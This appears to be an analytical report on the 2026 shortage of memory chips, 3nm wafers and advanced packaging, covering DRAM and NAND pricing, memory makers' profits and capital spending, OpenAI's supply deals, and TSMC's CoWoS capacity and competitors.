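So a buyer who paid $100 for conventional DRAM at the end of 2025 would pay about $380–$440 a year later. Prices had already risen by 45–50% in the last quarter of 2025, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*, so by the end of 2026 they would be 5.5 to 6.6 times their level in the third quarter of 2025.

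Counterpoint's figures give some independent support to TrendForce's price series. TechRadar reports that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year before. Shipments rose only 4%, so the average price per bit must have risen to about 4.5 times its earlier level. TrendForce's series gives 5.0 to 5.7 times for conventional DRAM over the same period. Counterpoint's average should be lower because its revenue includes HBM, whose contract prices fell in 2026.

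Price increases slowed in the second half, although server DRAM was still in short supply. In Evertiq, TrendForce cites price caps in long-term agreements and PC and phone makers who could hardly absorb further increases. 蘇 reports that suppliers had raised the share of smaller modules to suit demand, but shortages of components and of packaging and testing capacity kept them from providing the mix of products customers wanted.

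NAND flash weakened sooner. TrendForce cut its fourth-quarter forecast after Chinese cloud providers sharply reduced their 2027 orders for solid-state drives, according to *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026). The providers had trouble getting GPUs, held large stocks of drives and were slow to earn money from AI. Some also cut orders for server DRAM, but North American companies took that volume instead.

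### Why spot prices were higher than contract prices in November

The average spot price of an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip for PCs was $42.71 on 27 November, according to 권. DRAMeXchange's average for the same size of chip was $27.50 in October, up from $26 in September, Rojas reports. Rojas does not say which market that average describes, but a monthly DRAMeXchange price for PC memory is almost certainly a contract price. Spot buyers in late November were therefore paying about 55% more than October's contract price. Even if the contract price rose by the same percentage in November as it had in October, they were paying about 47% more.

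Contract customers get their memory first, leaving so little for the spot market that even a modest shortfall can raise the spot price sharply. 蘇 notes that price bands in long-term agreements for server DRAM kept some sellers' contract price increases below the market average.

DDR4 had the added problem that its main makers were abandoning it. On 27 November, the spot price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip was $60.33, or about $30 per gigabyte. DDR4, which is older and slower, cost about $43 per gigabyte, over 40% more.

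Both spot prices were slipping by November, each down less than 1% from the previous reading, while TrendForce still expected contract prices to rise over the quarter. Spot and contract prices can converge like this when small buyers cannot pay more. Spot prices would have to fall much further before contract customers could use them to demand lower prices.

### Whether memory makers are holding back supply

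Memory makers blame physical limits for the shortage. Micron said in December 2025 that the industry needed more cleanroom space, which was taking longer to build. It also said it was "disappointed" that it could not meet demand in any part of the market. It raised its planned capital spending for the fiscal year from $18 billion to about $20 billion.

In June, IDC's *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026), by the analyst Soo Kyoum Kim, disagreed and described supply as "more controlled than constrained". Kim argued that makers had learned from earlier slumps and were managing output carefully, favoring HBM and advanced products, and "letting pricing reflect scarcity rather than racing to fill every wafer". Kim also accepted that new factories take a long time.

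The word "control" could mean that makers leave machines idle, that they choose which products to make, or that they expand more slowly than they could. There is little evidence that they leave machines idle. IDC gives no figure for unused capacity, and TrendForce reported in September that suppliers' stocks were at historic lows. TrendForce also expected the three largest makers to add wafer capacity by buying cleanrooms and taking over space from other products, which they would have little reason to do if they had usable production lines sitting idle.

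Manufacturers' decisions about which types of memory to make are much better documented. DRAMeXchange described "disciplined production cuts by leading memory manufacturers" in consumer DRAM while prices for it were rising. The cuts free wafers for more profitable memory, so they reduce the supply of consumer DRAM without reducing the total supply of memory. Companies that need consumer DRAM, such as makers of set-top boxes, still have less of it to buy.

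Memory makers are also expanding slowly partly by choice. Samsung has said it installs equipment in finished cleanrooms according to demand, and Micron has expressed regret for the shortage while promising, in the same remarks, to be disciplined in its capital spending. Fear of another slump is a reasonable motive for this caution, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also points to the risk of future overcapacity. But high prices also reward the makers for expanding slowly. In the second quarter they earned nearly 60% more than in the first while shipping only slightly more memory.

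An October report seems to support the stronger charge. In *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, Han (2026) wrote that manufacturers were still restricting shipments and that industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. This forecast more plausibly describes what some customers outside the big contracts would receive, since a market-wide cut of that size would contradict TrendForce, which expected shipments to grow in the fourth quarter.

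The physical limits would have prevented makers from ending the shortage in 2026 even if they had wanted to. IDC's argument is stronger for 2027 and 2028, because the amount of new capacity in those years will depend on what makers decide now.

### OpenAI's supply deals and the 40% claim

In October 2025 OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix to secure memory for Stargate, its program of AI data centers. Press reports put the program's needs at about 900,000 wafers a month, or up to 40% of the world's DRAM output. Some later accounts say OpenAI already uses 40%.

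A letter of intent records a plan and usually does not oblige the buyer to take a particular volume. The 900,000 wafers a month were a projection for the program, equal to about 40 percent of world capacity of about 2.25 million. The projection and the percentage will change as OpenAI revises its plans and memory makers expand.

Estimates of actual use are far lower. In December 2025 TrendForce relayed an estimate from the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times that AI at all companies combined would account for nearly 20% of DRAM output in 2026, after allowing for the extra wafers that HBM needs. That estimate may be too low, since it came before much of the rush for general servers, but OpenAI alone could hardly have used twice as much. DRAMeXchange's figure of 22% for HBM also suggests lower use, since 22% of 2.25 million wafers a month is about 500,000 for all HBM customers worldwide.

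The electricity needed is another reason for doubt. Under the worked example's assumptions, one GB300 rack uses about 26 wafers' worth of HBM and CPU memory. With 900,000 wafers a month, OpenAI could equip about 34,000 racks a month. At 142 kilowatts each, one month's racks would draw nearly 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors, and the next month's racks would need as much again.

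The claim is also wrong because a share of wafers is not the same as a share of gigabytes. If 40% of the world's DRAM wafers went to HBM, and HBM needed three times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, HBM would make up only about 18% of the gigabytes produced. Other buyers would still lose 40% of the wafers.

OpenAI's plans did not start the shortage, though they may have encouraged other companies to order early. DRAMeXchange dates the change in the market to before the letters, in the third quarter of 2025, when more AI servers were going into use than expected and cloud providers began stockpiling DDR5.

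## Memory makers' record profits in early 2026

The price rises of early 2026 brought Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron their largest quarterly profits ever. Samsung's chip division, SK Hynix and Micron made a combined operating profit of about $78 billion in the quarters they reported in March and April, and about $186 billion in their latest quarters. Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of production, research and sales, before interest, tax and investment gains or losses.

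### Results by company

Samsung and SK Hynix report by calendar quarter. Micron's fiscal year ends around the start of September, so its fiscal second quarter, which it reported on 18 March, ran from late November to 26 February. SanDisk, an American maker of NAND flash, starts its fiscal year in July.

The spring figures come from company releases: Samsung (2026), Micron's *Record results and outlook reflect strategic value of memory in AI era* (2026), and the SK Hynix release reprinted in StorageNewsletter's *SK hynix* (2026). For the autumn, the Samsung figures come from 凤凰网科技's *三星三季度净利增逾5倍，手机业务亏损4亿美元* (2026) and the SK Hynix figures from Nam's *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (2026). The figures for the two American companies come from the Korean reporter 박, who covered Micron in *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'* (2026) and SanDisk in *샌디스크, 1Q 매출 378% 급증…데이터센터가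 성장 견인* (2026). Changes are from a year earlier unless marked otherwise.

| Company and quarter in 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit | Margin | Change in revenue | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, whole group, January–March | 133.9 trillion won | 57.2 trillion won | 43% | +69% | +756% |
| Samsung, whole group, July–September | 195.3 trillion won | 107.4 trillion won | 55% | +127% | +783% |
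| Samsung, chip division, January–March | 81.7 trillion won | 53.7 trillion won | 66% | +86% on the previous quarter | about +4,800% |
| Samsung, chip division, July–September | 147.1 trillion won | 106.5 trillion won | 72% | +344% | +1,421% |
| SK Hynix, January–March | 52.6 trillion won | 37.6 trillion won | 72% | +198% | +406% |
| SK Hynix, July–September | 104.6 trillion won | 83.3 trillion won | 80% | +328% | +632% |
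| Micron, to 26 February | $23.9 billion | $16.1 billion | 68% | +196% | +810% |
| Micron, to 3 September | $54.2 billion | $43.8 billion | 81% | +379% | +1,097% |
| SanDisk, to 2 October | $11.0 billion | $8.9 billion (adjusted) | 80% | +378% | +25% on the previous quarter |

Samsung also sells phones, televisions and screens, so its chip division is a better comparison with the other companies. The division includes a foundry as well as memory, and Samsung reported that foundry earnings fell in the first quarter, so memory alone probably had a margin above 66%.

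SK Hynix's first-quarter margin of 72% was well above the 58% at TSMC, a company that The Korea Times (2026) describes as the industry's benchmark. Micron's margin was a little lower than SK Hynix's, probably in part because Micron's quarter included December, before the steepest price rises.

Micron underestimated how much memory prices would rise, even though it negotiates them itself. In March it forecast revenue of about $33.5 billion for the following quarter. In June it reported $41.46 billion, 24% above its forecast (Micron, 2026).

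Net profit is a poorer guide to the memory business than operating profit. In the first quarter, SK Hynix's net profit of 40.3 trillion won was higher than its operating profit. In the third quarter, its net profit was 39.8 trillion won, less than half its operating profit (SK hynix, 2026). Tax cannot explain both results, but swings in the value of investments probably can, because SK Hynix has a large investment in Kioxia, a Japanese maker of NAND flash.

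### Why profit rose faster than revenue

A chip factory pays the same for machines, electricity, chemicals and staff whatever its chips sell for. Micron's revenue rose by 75%, from $13.6 billion in the quarter that ended in November 2025 to $23.9 billion in the quarter that ended in February 2026, while its cost of goods sold rose by 2%, from $6.0 billion to $6.1 billion. Its operating profit rose by 98 cents for each extra dollar of revenue.

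Many of these costs are depreciation, which spreads the price of machines Micron has already bought over the years they will run. Micron's depreciation and amortization came to $4.5 billion in the six months to February, equal to more than a third of its cost of goods sold.

In a simple example, a memory maker earns $10,000 from the chips on one wafer, which cost $7,000 to make and sell, and then the price doubles.

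| Per wafer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Operating profit | $3,000 | $13,000 |
| Margin | 30% | 65% |

Revenue rises by 100% and profit by 333%. As long as costs stay the same, profit rises by as many dollars as revenue, but from a smaller base:

growth in profit = growth in revenue ÷ old margin

In the example, 100% ÷ 0.30 = 333%. Micron's margin was 22% in the quarter to February 2025, and its revenue grew by 196% over the following year, so the formula gives profit growth of 891%. Profit actually grew by 810%, because costs rose somewhat.

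The formula also explains why SK Hynix's profit grew only half as fast as Micron's in percentage terms, although their revenue grew at almost the same rate. SK Hynix started with a margin of about 42%. Samsung's chip division started close to zero, with an operating profit of 1.1 trillion won in the first quarter of 2025, according to *Samsung's memory division posts massive profits for Q1, smartphones still profitable*. The division's profit growth of about 4,800% is mostly a result of that low base, so the margins in the table allow a better comparison of the three companies.

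As margins approach 100%, profit growth gets closer to revenue growth. In its latest quarter, Micron's revenue rose 30.8% from the quarter before and its operating profit rose 31.3%. Its margins may also be close to their peak. Micron expected a gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs alone) of about 86.25% for the quarter to November, down slightly from 87.0%, according to 财联社's *美光第四财季业绩、下季指引均超预期，盘后股价小幅震荡* (2026).

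Profits also fall faster than prices. If a company with an 80% margin has to halve its prices, its profit falls by more than 60%, but it still makes money. With its 22% margin in early 2025, Micron would have made a heavy loss after the same price cut.

### How much came from price and how much from volume

Nearly all of the DRAM market's revenue growth came from higher prices. In Counterpoint's figures for the third quarter of 2026, revenue was up 369% from a year earlier and shipments were up about 4%, so the average price per bit was about 4.5 times its earlier level (4.69 / 1.04). Quarterly revenue rose from about $43 billion to nearly $200 billion. At the old prices, 4% more memory would have added less than $2 billion, and higher prices account for the remaining $155 billion or so.

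The 4% is the least certain number in this calculation, because TechRadar reports that shipments rose by that much "in the quarter", which could also mean growth since the second quarter of 2026. But even if shipments had grown by 20% over the year, as Micron had expected for 2026, the average price would still have risen to 3.9 times its earlier level.

Counterpoint put the average price at $1.90 per gigabit, or about $15 per gigabyte, which implies about $3.40 per gigabyte a year earlier. At the peak of the previous boom, in 2018, memory for servers cost about $1 per gigabit.

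Although AI demand caused the shortage, conventional DRAM, which also goes into PCs, phones and ordinary servers, contributed more to the increase than HBM did. Counterpoint found that HBM revenue nearly doubled, but its share of DRAM revenue fell because sales of conventional DRAM grew faster.

NAND flash followed a similar pattern over the year. SanDisk's gross margin rose from 29.9% to 85.1% as its revenue grew 4.8-fold. Its production costs were therefore about $1.6 billion in both quarters, so it can't have shipped much more storage unless its cost per bit fell sharply.

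Volume has recently mattered more. SanDisk's managers attributed about 60% of the latest quarter's revenue growth to volume and 40% to price, according to 赵 in *闪迪电话会*. Revenue rose 23% from the previous quarter, so volume contributed about 14 percentage points and price about 9.

### Who paid

Micron divides its sales among four business units, so readers can see which customers paid more. The figures for September come from 财联社.

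| Micron business unit | Revenue, quarter to February 2025 | To February 2026 | To September 2026 | Gross margin in the same quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud memory | $2.9 billion | $7.7 billion | $16.3 billion | 55%, 74%, 83% |
| Core data center | $1.8 billion | $5.7 billion | $18.0 billion | 47%, 74%, 90% |
| Mobile and client (phones and PCs) | $2.2 billion | $7.7 billion | $13.1 billion | 15%, 79%, 90% |
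| Automotive and embedded | $1.0 billion | $2.7 billion | $6.8 billion | 21%, 68%, 84% |

Data center customers accounted for the largest share of Micron's revenue, about 56% in the quarter to February 2026 and 63% in the quarter to September. But in the February quarter Micron earned its highest margin on phone and PC memory. The unit that sells this memory raised its operating margin from 1% a year earlier to 76%, and brought in 35% of Micron's revenue growth over the year.

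The cloud unit had the lowest gross margin in the September quarter, probably in part because HBM buyers had agreed their 2026 prices before the steepest increases. Micron told investors that it had contracts for most of its 2027 HBM supply at much higher prices and expected the gap in profitability between HBM and conventional DRAM to narrow.

Counterpoint put industry-wide DRAM revenue at $97 billion in the first quarter, and TrendForce's figures imply about $155 billion in the second and $193 billion in the third, for a nine-month total of about $445 billion. If other makers sold roughly the same share to data centers as Micron, data center customers paid about $265 billion of that total and everyone else about $180 billion. This split is approximate because Micron's revenue includes NAND flash and its rivals have different customers.

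Samsung both sells and buys memory. In the third quarter, its phone unit lost 0.6 trillion won, after a profit of 3.6 trillion won a year earlier, while its chip division's profit rose by about 99 trillion won. The phone unit's decline equaled about 4% of the chip division's gain. In its first-quarter results, Samsung partly attributed lower earnings at Harman, its car electronics and audio company, to memory constraints, and lower earnings from small and medium screens to higher memory prices.

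Consumers are also buying less. SanDisk's consumer sales fell 39% from a year earlier, to $397 million, while its data center sales rose 61% in one quarter to $4.8 billion, about 12 times its consumer sales.

### Memory's share of cloud providers' spending

Cloud providers' capital spending is the money they put into things they will use for years, such as servers and buildings. On 25 August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and NAND flash would account for 47% of the major cloud providers' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It forecast that their total capital spending would rise by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027.

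Together these four percentages determine how much would be left for everything else, including accelerators, networks, buildings and power equipment. With total spending in 2025 set at 100, they give:

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total capital spending | 198 | 297 |
| Memory | 93 | 202 |
| Everything else | 105 | 95 |

The 2026 estimate is plausible by this test. If memory took 20% of spending in 2025, for instance, spending on everything else would still have grown by about 31% in 2026, from 80 to 105 on a scale where total 2025 spending is 100.

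The 2027 estimate is much harder to accept because it implies that spending on memory would more than double while spending on everything else fell by about 9%. Cloud providers can use memory only in servers, alongside processors that they also have to buy. They would need to spend less on accelerators and buildings even as their total budgets grew by half.

Higher prices could raise cloud providers' memory spending in 2027 to 2.2 times its 2026 level, but prices would have to keep climbing. If conventional DRAM stayed at its fourth-quarter 2026 contract price throughout 2027, its average price would be roughly 24–31% higher than in 2026. Cloud providers would then have to buy about 70% more memory to spend that much, far more than the industry's planned growth could supply unless other customers gave up a large part of theirs.

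More expensive HBM would close some of the gap. MS Hwang, a research director at Counterpoint, said in October that HBM4 was heading toward $4 per gigabit, about twice the DRAM average. However, TrendForce made its estimate before Chinese cloud providers cut their orders for solid-state drives and before it lowered its forecast for NAND flash prices. The 68% is best read as what would happen if memory prices kept rising steeply, and the 47% for 2026 is the safer figure to quote.

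### What the memory makers did with the money

In the six months to February, Micron spent most of its cash on factories and debt repayment. It spent $11.8 billion on property and equipment, of which government incentives covered $2.3 billion, and repaid $4.6 billion of debt. Shareholders received about $0.9 billion through dividends and share buybacks. In March the board raised the quarterly dividend by 30%, but only to 15 cents a share, or about $170 million a quarter in total.

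Micron then invested well over the roughly $20 billion it had planned in December 2025. Its operating cash flow of $89.7 billion and free cash flow of $62.3 billion for the fiscal year that ended in September imply net capital spending of about $27.4 billion.

Micron's net capital spending more than doubled, from $5.0 billion in the February quarter to $10.8 billion in the September quarter, but its operating cash flow grew much faster. Capital spending therefore fell from 42% of operating cash flow to about 24%. Some of the new cash came from customers paying in advance. Micron's long-term liabilities under customer contracts, for goods it still owes them, rose from $0.6 billion to $12.9 billion in one quarter.

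According to Korea Economic Daily's *SK Hynix First-Quarter Operating Profit Jumps Fivefold to $26 Billion*, SK Hynix also planned in April to spend sharply more on the M15X plant, the Yongin cluster and EUV machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on a wafer. In October it announced another large increase for 2027. By then its cash exceeded its debt by 98.7 trillion won, according to 杨 (2026) in *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*.

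SK Hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, Nam reports, including at least 30 trillion won in dividends and more than 60 trillion won in share buybacks. The total equals about 58% of the company's net profit for the first nine months of the year. The third-quarter dividend of 20,000 won a share includes 10,000 won from gains on the Kioxia investment.

Samsung announced a third-quarter cash dividend of 30 trillion won, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung’s Q3 Operating Profit Tops 100 Trillion Won on Chip Demand* (2026). That is about 40% of the quarter's net profit, which Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026) put at 75.1 trillion won.

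SanDisk has gone furthest in returning cash to shareholders, promising them all of its surplus. In the latest quarter, it spent $5 billion of its $5.7 billion in free cash flow on buying back shares.

These payments are relevant to the dispute over whether memory makers are holding back supply. Money no longer limits how fast the large makers can build. Construction and equipment still take years, but SK Hynix and Samsung could afford more of both and have chosen to give tens of trillions of won to shareholders. This supports IDC's view that caution, as well as physical limits, is slowing the expansion, but it does not show that the companies coordinated their decisions.

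## The shortage of 3nm wafers and advanced packaging

Shortages of 3nm wafers and advanced packaging, as well as memory, held back AI servers in 2026. TSMC could not make enough of the wafers used for the newest accelerators, or join enough accelerators to their HBM. On 30 April, TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reported that both were bottlenecks and that the packaging shortage had spread to production equipment and materials.

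In January, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that he had asked cloud providers whether they would have enough electricity for their data centers. He said they replied that they had started work on power five or six years earlier, and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck", according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*.

### Why demand converged on 3nm

TrendForce attributes the 3nm shortage mainly to timing. Accelerators were moving from 4nm to 3nm between late 2025 and 2026. Phone and PC processors usually move to each new generation first, which frees capacity on the older one, but most high-end models had not yet moved to 2nm. Both groups therefore needed the same production lines at once.

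According to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, SemiAnalysis, 12 March 2026), NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium3 and parts of AMD's MI400 all use 3nm wafers, as do NVIDIA's new Vera CPU and the switch chips in its racks. Phone chips from Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek already used them, as did some of Intel's PC processors.

Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI chips, including CPUs and network chips for AI servers, would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, which would cut everyone else's share from about 40% to 14%. For phone and PC makers to get as many 3nm wafers in 2027 as in 2026, total output would have to nearly triple (40 / 14 = 2.9). Some of those customers will move to 2nm anyway, but Chiam and colleagues expect the shortage to push others there sooner. The 2027 estimate is much less certain than the 2026 one because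 it comes from a model that depends on what customers plan to order.

Customers had almost no alternative to TSMC. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced chipmaking at about 90%, and TrendForce says Samsung and Intel are behind it in making 3nm chips for other companies. Chip designers also have to fit each design to one foundry's production process, so switching foundries means redoing much of the work. Most designers settle their designs one to three years before production, so a company short of wafers in early 2026 had usually committed to TSMC by 2025.

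Samsung has won some orders. Zeng (2026), in *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion*, an IDC forecast, mentions a $16.5 billion agreement with Tesla and an order for NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU accelerator. NVIDIA acquired the LPU business with its existing arrangements at Samsung, so the second order is weak evidence that companies are leaving TSMC.

TSMC was also slow to expand. The AI building boom began in late 2022, but according to Chiam and colleagues, TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its earlier peak until 2025. By then the company lacked cleanroom space, the same limit memory makers faced.

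Phone and PC chips have since begun to move to 2nm. In the third quarter of 2026, 2nm brought in 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue, with demand from both phones and AI, according to 华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026), a Chinese news report on TSMC's October earnings call. But 3nm wafers were still short in September, so the move had not freed enough capacity to meet demand.

### From finished chips to a tested package

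TSMC's machines print a chip's pattern through a mask called a reticle, and the largest area they can print in one exposure is 26 by 33 millimeters, or 858 square millimeters. A chip cannot normally be larger than that. Designers who want a more powerful accelerator therefore split it into several chips and connect them so closely that they work almost as one. CoWoS, short for chip on wafer on substrate, makes those connections, and it also links the processor chips to their HBM:

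1. Technicians test the chips on the finished wafer, cut the wafer apart and keep the good chips. The HBM arrives as finished stacks from a memory maker.
2. On a separate wafer-sized carrier, TSMC builds interposers, thin layers with much finer wiring than a circuit board can hold. An interposer can be one piece of silicon or a layer of resin and wiring with small silicon bridges inside it.
3. Machines place the processor chips and HBM stacks side by side on each interposer and bond them through thousands of tiny solder bumps.
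4. TSMC seals the chips in resin, thins the carrier, adds larger bumps underneath and cuts it into modules.
5. TSMC or an outside company mounts each module on a substrate, a small, stiff board that spreads the connections far enough apart to reach the server's circuit board.
6. Technicians test the package, first on its own and then in conditions like those in a server.

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes an accelerator's processor chips roughly 16 weeks before the accelerator ships and packages them roughly 8 weeks before it ships. CoWoS packaging can't start without the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so a late memory delivery also delays processor chips that are already finished.

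Mistakes at this stage are expensive because a failed package may ruin several good processors and HBM stacks. Heat is one cause of failure. Silicon, resin and the substrate expand by different amounts as they warm, which can bend the package and break its connections. This mechanical stress gets worse as packages grow. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held on 16 April, Wei called it "a very tough challenge".

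### Why larger packages use up capacity

Packagers measure interposers in reticles. In October, Wei said TSMC was producing five-reticle packages and developing nine- and 14-reticle versions, 华尔街见闻 reported. The carrier is normally a round wafer 300 millimeters across, so the number of packages it yields depends on their size and shape.

The table assumes square interposers in straight rows, no gaps for cutting, and an unusable rim of 3 millimeters. The last column applies the result to 125,000 wafers, TSMC's monthly target for CoWoS.

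| Interposer size | Area | Side | Interposers per wafer | From 125,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 reticles | 4,290 mm² | 65.5 mm | 12 | 1,500,000 |
| 9 reticles | 7,722 mm² | 87.9 mm | 5 | 625,000 |
| 14 reticles | 12,012 mm² | 109.6 mm | 3 | 375,000 |

Going from five reticles to nine makes each interposer 80% larger but cuts the number per wafer by 58%, from twelve to five, because larger squares leave more of the round wafer unused. The twelve smaller interposers cover 73% of the wafer, while the five larger ones cover 55%. Actual yields would be lower because some packages fail.

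Counterpoint Research's *Foundry Monthly Intelligence Report, April 2026* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra will have two processor chips on each interposer instead of four, with two interposers joined in one module. It attributes the change to the reticle limit, bending, cost and the shortage of CoWoS capacity. Assuming, for illustration, that a four-chip interposer has the area of nine reticles and a two-chip interposer the area of five, a wafer would hold 20 processor chips in the first design and 24 in the second. Splitting the package could therefore let the same line produce 20% more GPUs.

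Rectangular panels would waste less space than round wafers. In April, TSMC was building a pilot line for its version, CoPoS (chip on panel on substrate), and Wei expected production "a couple of years later". Counterpoint thinks NVIDIA's Feynman GPU, due in 2028, will probably still use CoWoS, so panels are unlikely to relieve this shortage.

### Capacity, output and prices

On 30 March, Zeng reported that TSMC had raised its monthly targets to 165,000 wafers for 3nm and 125,000 for CoWoS, but did not say when TSMC would reach them. A month later, TrendForce reported that TSMC planned to expand CoWoS capacity by more than 60% by 2027, without giving a starting figure. It is unclear whether 125,000 is the starting point, which would bring capacity to more than 200,000 wafers a month, or the goal, which would mean TSMC started from about 78,000.

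The two wafer counts also can't be compared directly, because a 3nm wafer holds about 60 chips of the largest printable size, while a CoWoS wafer holds a dozen or fewer large packages. So 125,000 CoWoS wafers can be too few even though TSMC makes only slightly more 3nm wafers and uses many of those for phone chips that don't need CoWoS.

TSMC's accounts show that 3nm output is growing. In the first quarter, 3nm brought in 25% of wafer revenue, and total revenue was $35.9 billion. In the third quarter the figures were 33% and $46.7 billion. If wafers made up the same part of total revenue in both quarters, revenue from 3nm rose by about 70%:

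(0.33 × 46.7) / (0.25 × 35.9) = 1.72

Zeng reported that TSMC had raised wafer prices by more than 5%. Unless the increase was far larger, most of this growth came from selling more wafers or from customers choosing more expensive versions of 3nm. Memory makers' revenue, by contrast, rose mostly because of higher prices.

Creative Strategies' *The GPU Tsunami* roughly estimates demand for the most advanced wafers at 110–120% of capacity. Supply would then cover 83–91% of demand, a shortfall similar to some estimates for memory. Yet TSMC's operating margin barely changed, from 58.1% in the first quarter to 58.7% in the third, while SK Hynix's rose from 72% to 80%.

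TSMC says it chose not to take full advantage of the shortage. Wei told analysts in April that customers were partners and that TSMC would not change its prices dramatically. *C.C. Wei on EMIB, memory envy* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July he also rejected the idea that TSMC should use its position to earn windfall margins. TSMC still earned a gross margin of 66.4% in the third quarter, well above its long-term goal of at least 56%, and the margin would have been higher without the cost of running its new 2nm lines.

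TSMC also has a business reason to limit its price increases. It depends on customers who design their chips for its factories years in advance, and steep increases would give them a reason to try Samsung or Intel for the next design. Memory buyers have less reason to remember who charged them most, because memory from one maker can often replace memory from another.

### Who got the capacity

When a supplier holds its price below what buyers would pay, it has to ration its output another way. At TSMC, booking early mattered a lot. TrendForce says NVIDIA was among the first to see capacity tightening and secured large volumes of 4nm and 3nm wafers and CoWoS capacity, along with HBM, solid-state drives, circuit boards, substrates and a special glass cloth that substrate makers use.

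The range of parts NVIDIA ordered probably mattered as much as when it ordered them, since one missing part holds up all the others. NVIDIA could book the whole set because it buys more accelerator parts than anyone else and could be fairly sure of selling the finished accelerators.

Google also had strong demand, but TrendForce reports that it secured critical parts late and that the resulting shortages held back growth. Chiam and colleagues note, however, that Google's seventh-generation TPU was already in production on 3nm in 2025, before NVIDIA's and Amazon's 3nm accelerators. TrendForce doesn't say which parts Google lacked or how much TPU production it lost.

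The disadvantage may be temporary. Counterpoint Research expects production of one of Google's next TPUs, the v8t, to reach 2.5 million units in 2027. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that Amazon had also obtained more 3nm capacity after sending more AI chip designs to TSMC. NVIDIA and Apple still dominated advanced wafers and packaging.

Accounts differ on how much TSMC favors some customers when it allocates scarce capacity. Wei said in April that "we do not pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers". Chiam and colleagues describe TSMC as a "kingmaker" that gives AI companies clear priority over makers of consumer electronics, because AI chips are larger and sell for more and AI companies account for most of TSMC's growth. High-performance computing, the category that includes accelerators, rose from 61% of TSMC's revenue in the first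 quarter to 68% in the third, while phones fell from 26% to 21%. That shift could reflect priority for AI companies, but expensive memory had also weakened demand for cheaper phones.

Phones are also the largest remaining source of 3nm wafers that AI companies could take over. Chiam and colleagues estimated that phone chips would use 437,000 wafers in 2026. If TSMC moved a quarter of those to accelerators, it could make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs (enough for some 9,700 of NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks) or about 1.5 million more TPUs. That is only about six Rubin GPUs per wafer, although a wafer has room for about 60 of the largest chips, enough for about 30 GPUs at two chips each. The estimate probably allows for defects and for the 3nm CPUs and switch chips that go into the same racks. The extra GPUs would still need HBM and packaging.

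### Outside packagers and Intel's EMIB

TSMC passes some of the CoWoS work to outside companies, mainly Amkor of the United States and SPIL, which is part of the Taiwanese group ASE. According to Zeng, ASE is growing mainly in testing chips while they are still on the wafer and in mounting finished modules on substrates. The step in between, bonding chips to the interposer, therefore stays largely in TSMC's own factories.

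Outside companies can do all of the packaging for some products. NVIDIA had Amkor package H200 GPUs, an older model, for sale in China, and Zeng expects ASE to take on more full packaging. But expansion by these partners had not ended the shortage by July, when TSMC described its CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*).

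Intel's embedded multi-die interconnect bridge (EMIB) replaces the large interposer with small silicon bridges. Substrate makers cut small hollows in the substrate and set a bridge into each one, under the edges of two neighboring chips. The bridge carries the dense wiring between those chips, and all other connections run straight down into the substrate. Each bridge is only a few millimeters across, so one silicon wafer supplies far more packages with bridges than it could with full interposers. Package size also no longer depends on how many large interposers fit on a round wafer.

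This makes EMIB attractive for very large accelerators. Morgan Stanley's Charlie Chan raised this point with TSMC in April. Chiam and colleagues report that Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU are adopting EMIB to different degrees. TrendForce adds that Intel benefits from its US factories, and names another alternative, FOEB, which also connects chips through small bridges.

An EMIB substrate is harder to make because it has to hold the bridges in exactly the right place and carry more of the wiring. Customers also have to design a package for EMIB from the start and show that it works reliably, so they cannot quickly switch an accelerator that is already in production.

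Wei has been relaxed about the competition in public. In July he welcomed rivals' packaging as extra flexibility for customers and suggested that tight packaging had already held back their growth somewhat, according to *TSMC welcomes EMIB relief as MediaTek pressure eases* (Liu, 2026). Losing some packaging work would do TSMC limited harm, because advanced packaging brought in slightly more than 10% of its revenue in 2025, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, and an accelerator that Intel packages usually still contains TSMC's chips. If more packaging elsewhere lets a customer order more wafers, TSMC may gain more than it loses.

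### Substrates and glass cloth

A substrate has a core of resin reinforced with glass cloth, and thin layers of copper wiring and insulating film cover both sides. T-glass, a cloth from the Japanese company Nitto Boseki, expands very little when heated. This helps keep large packages flat, so makers of big accelerators have few good substitutes for it.

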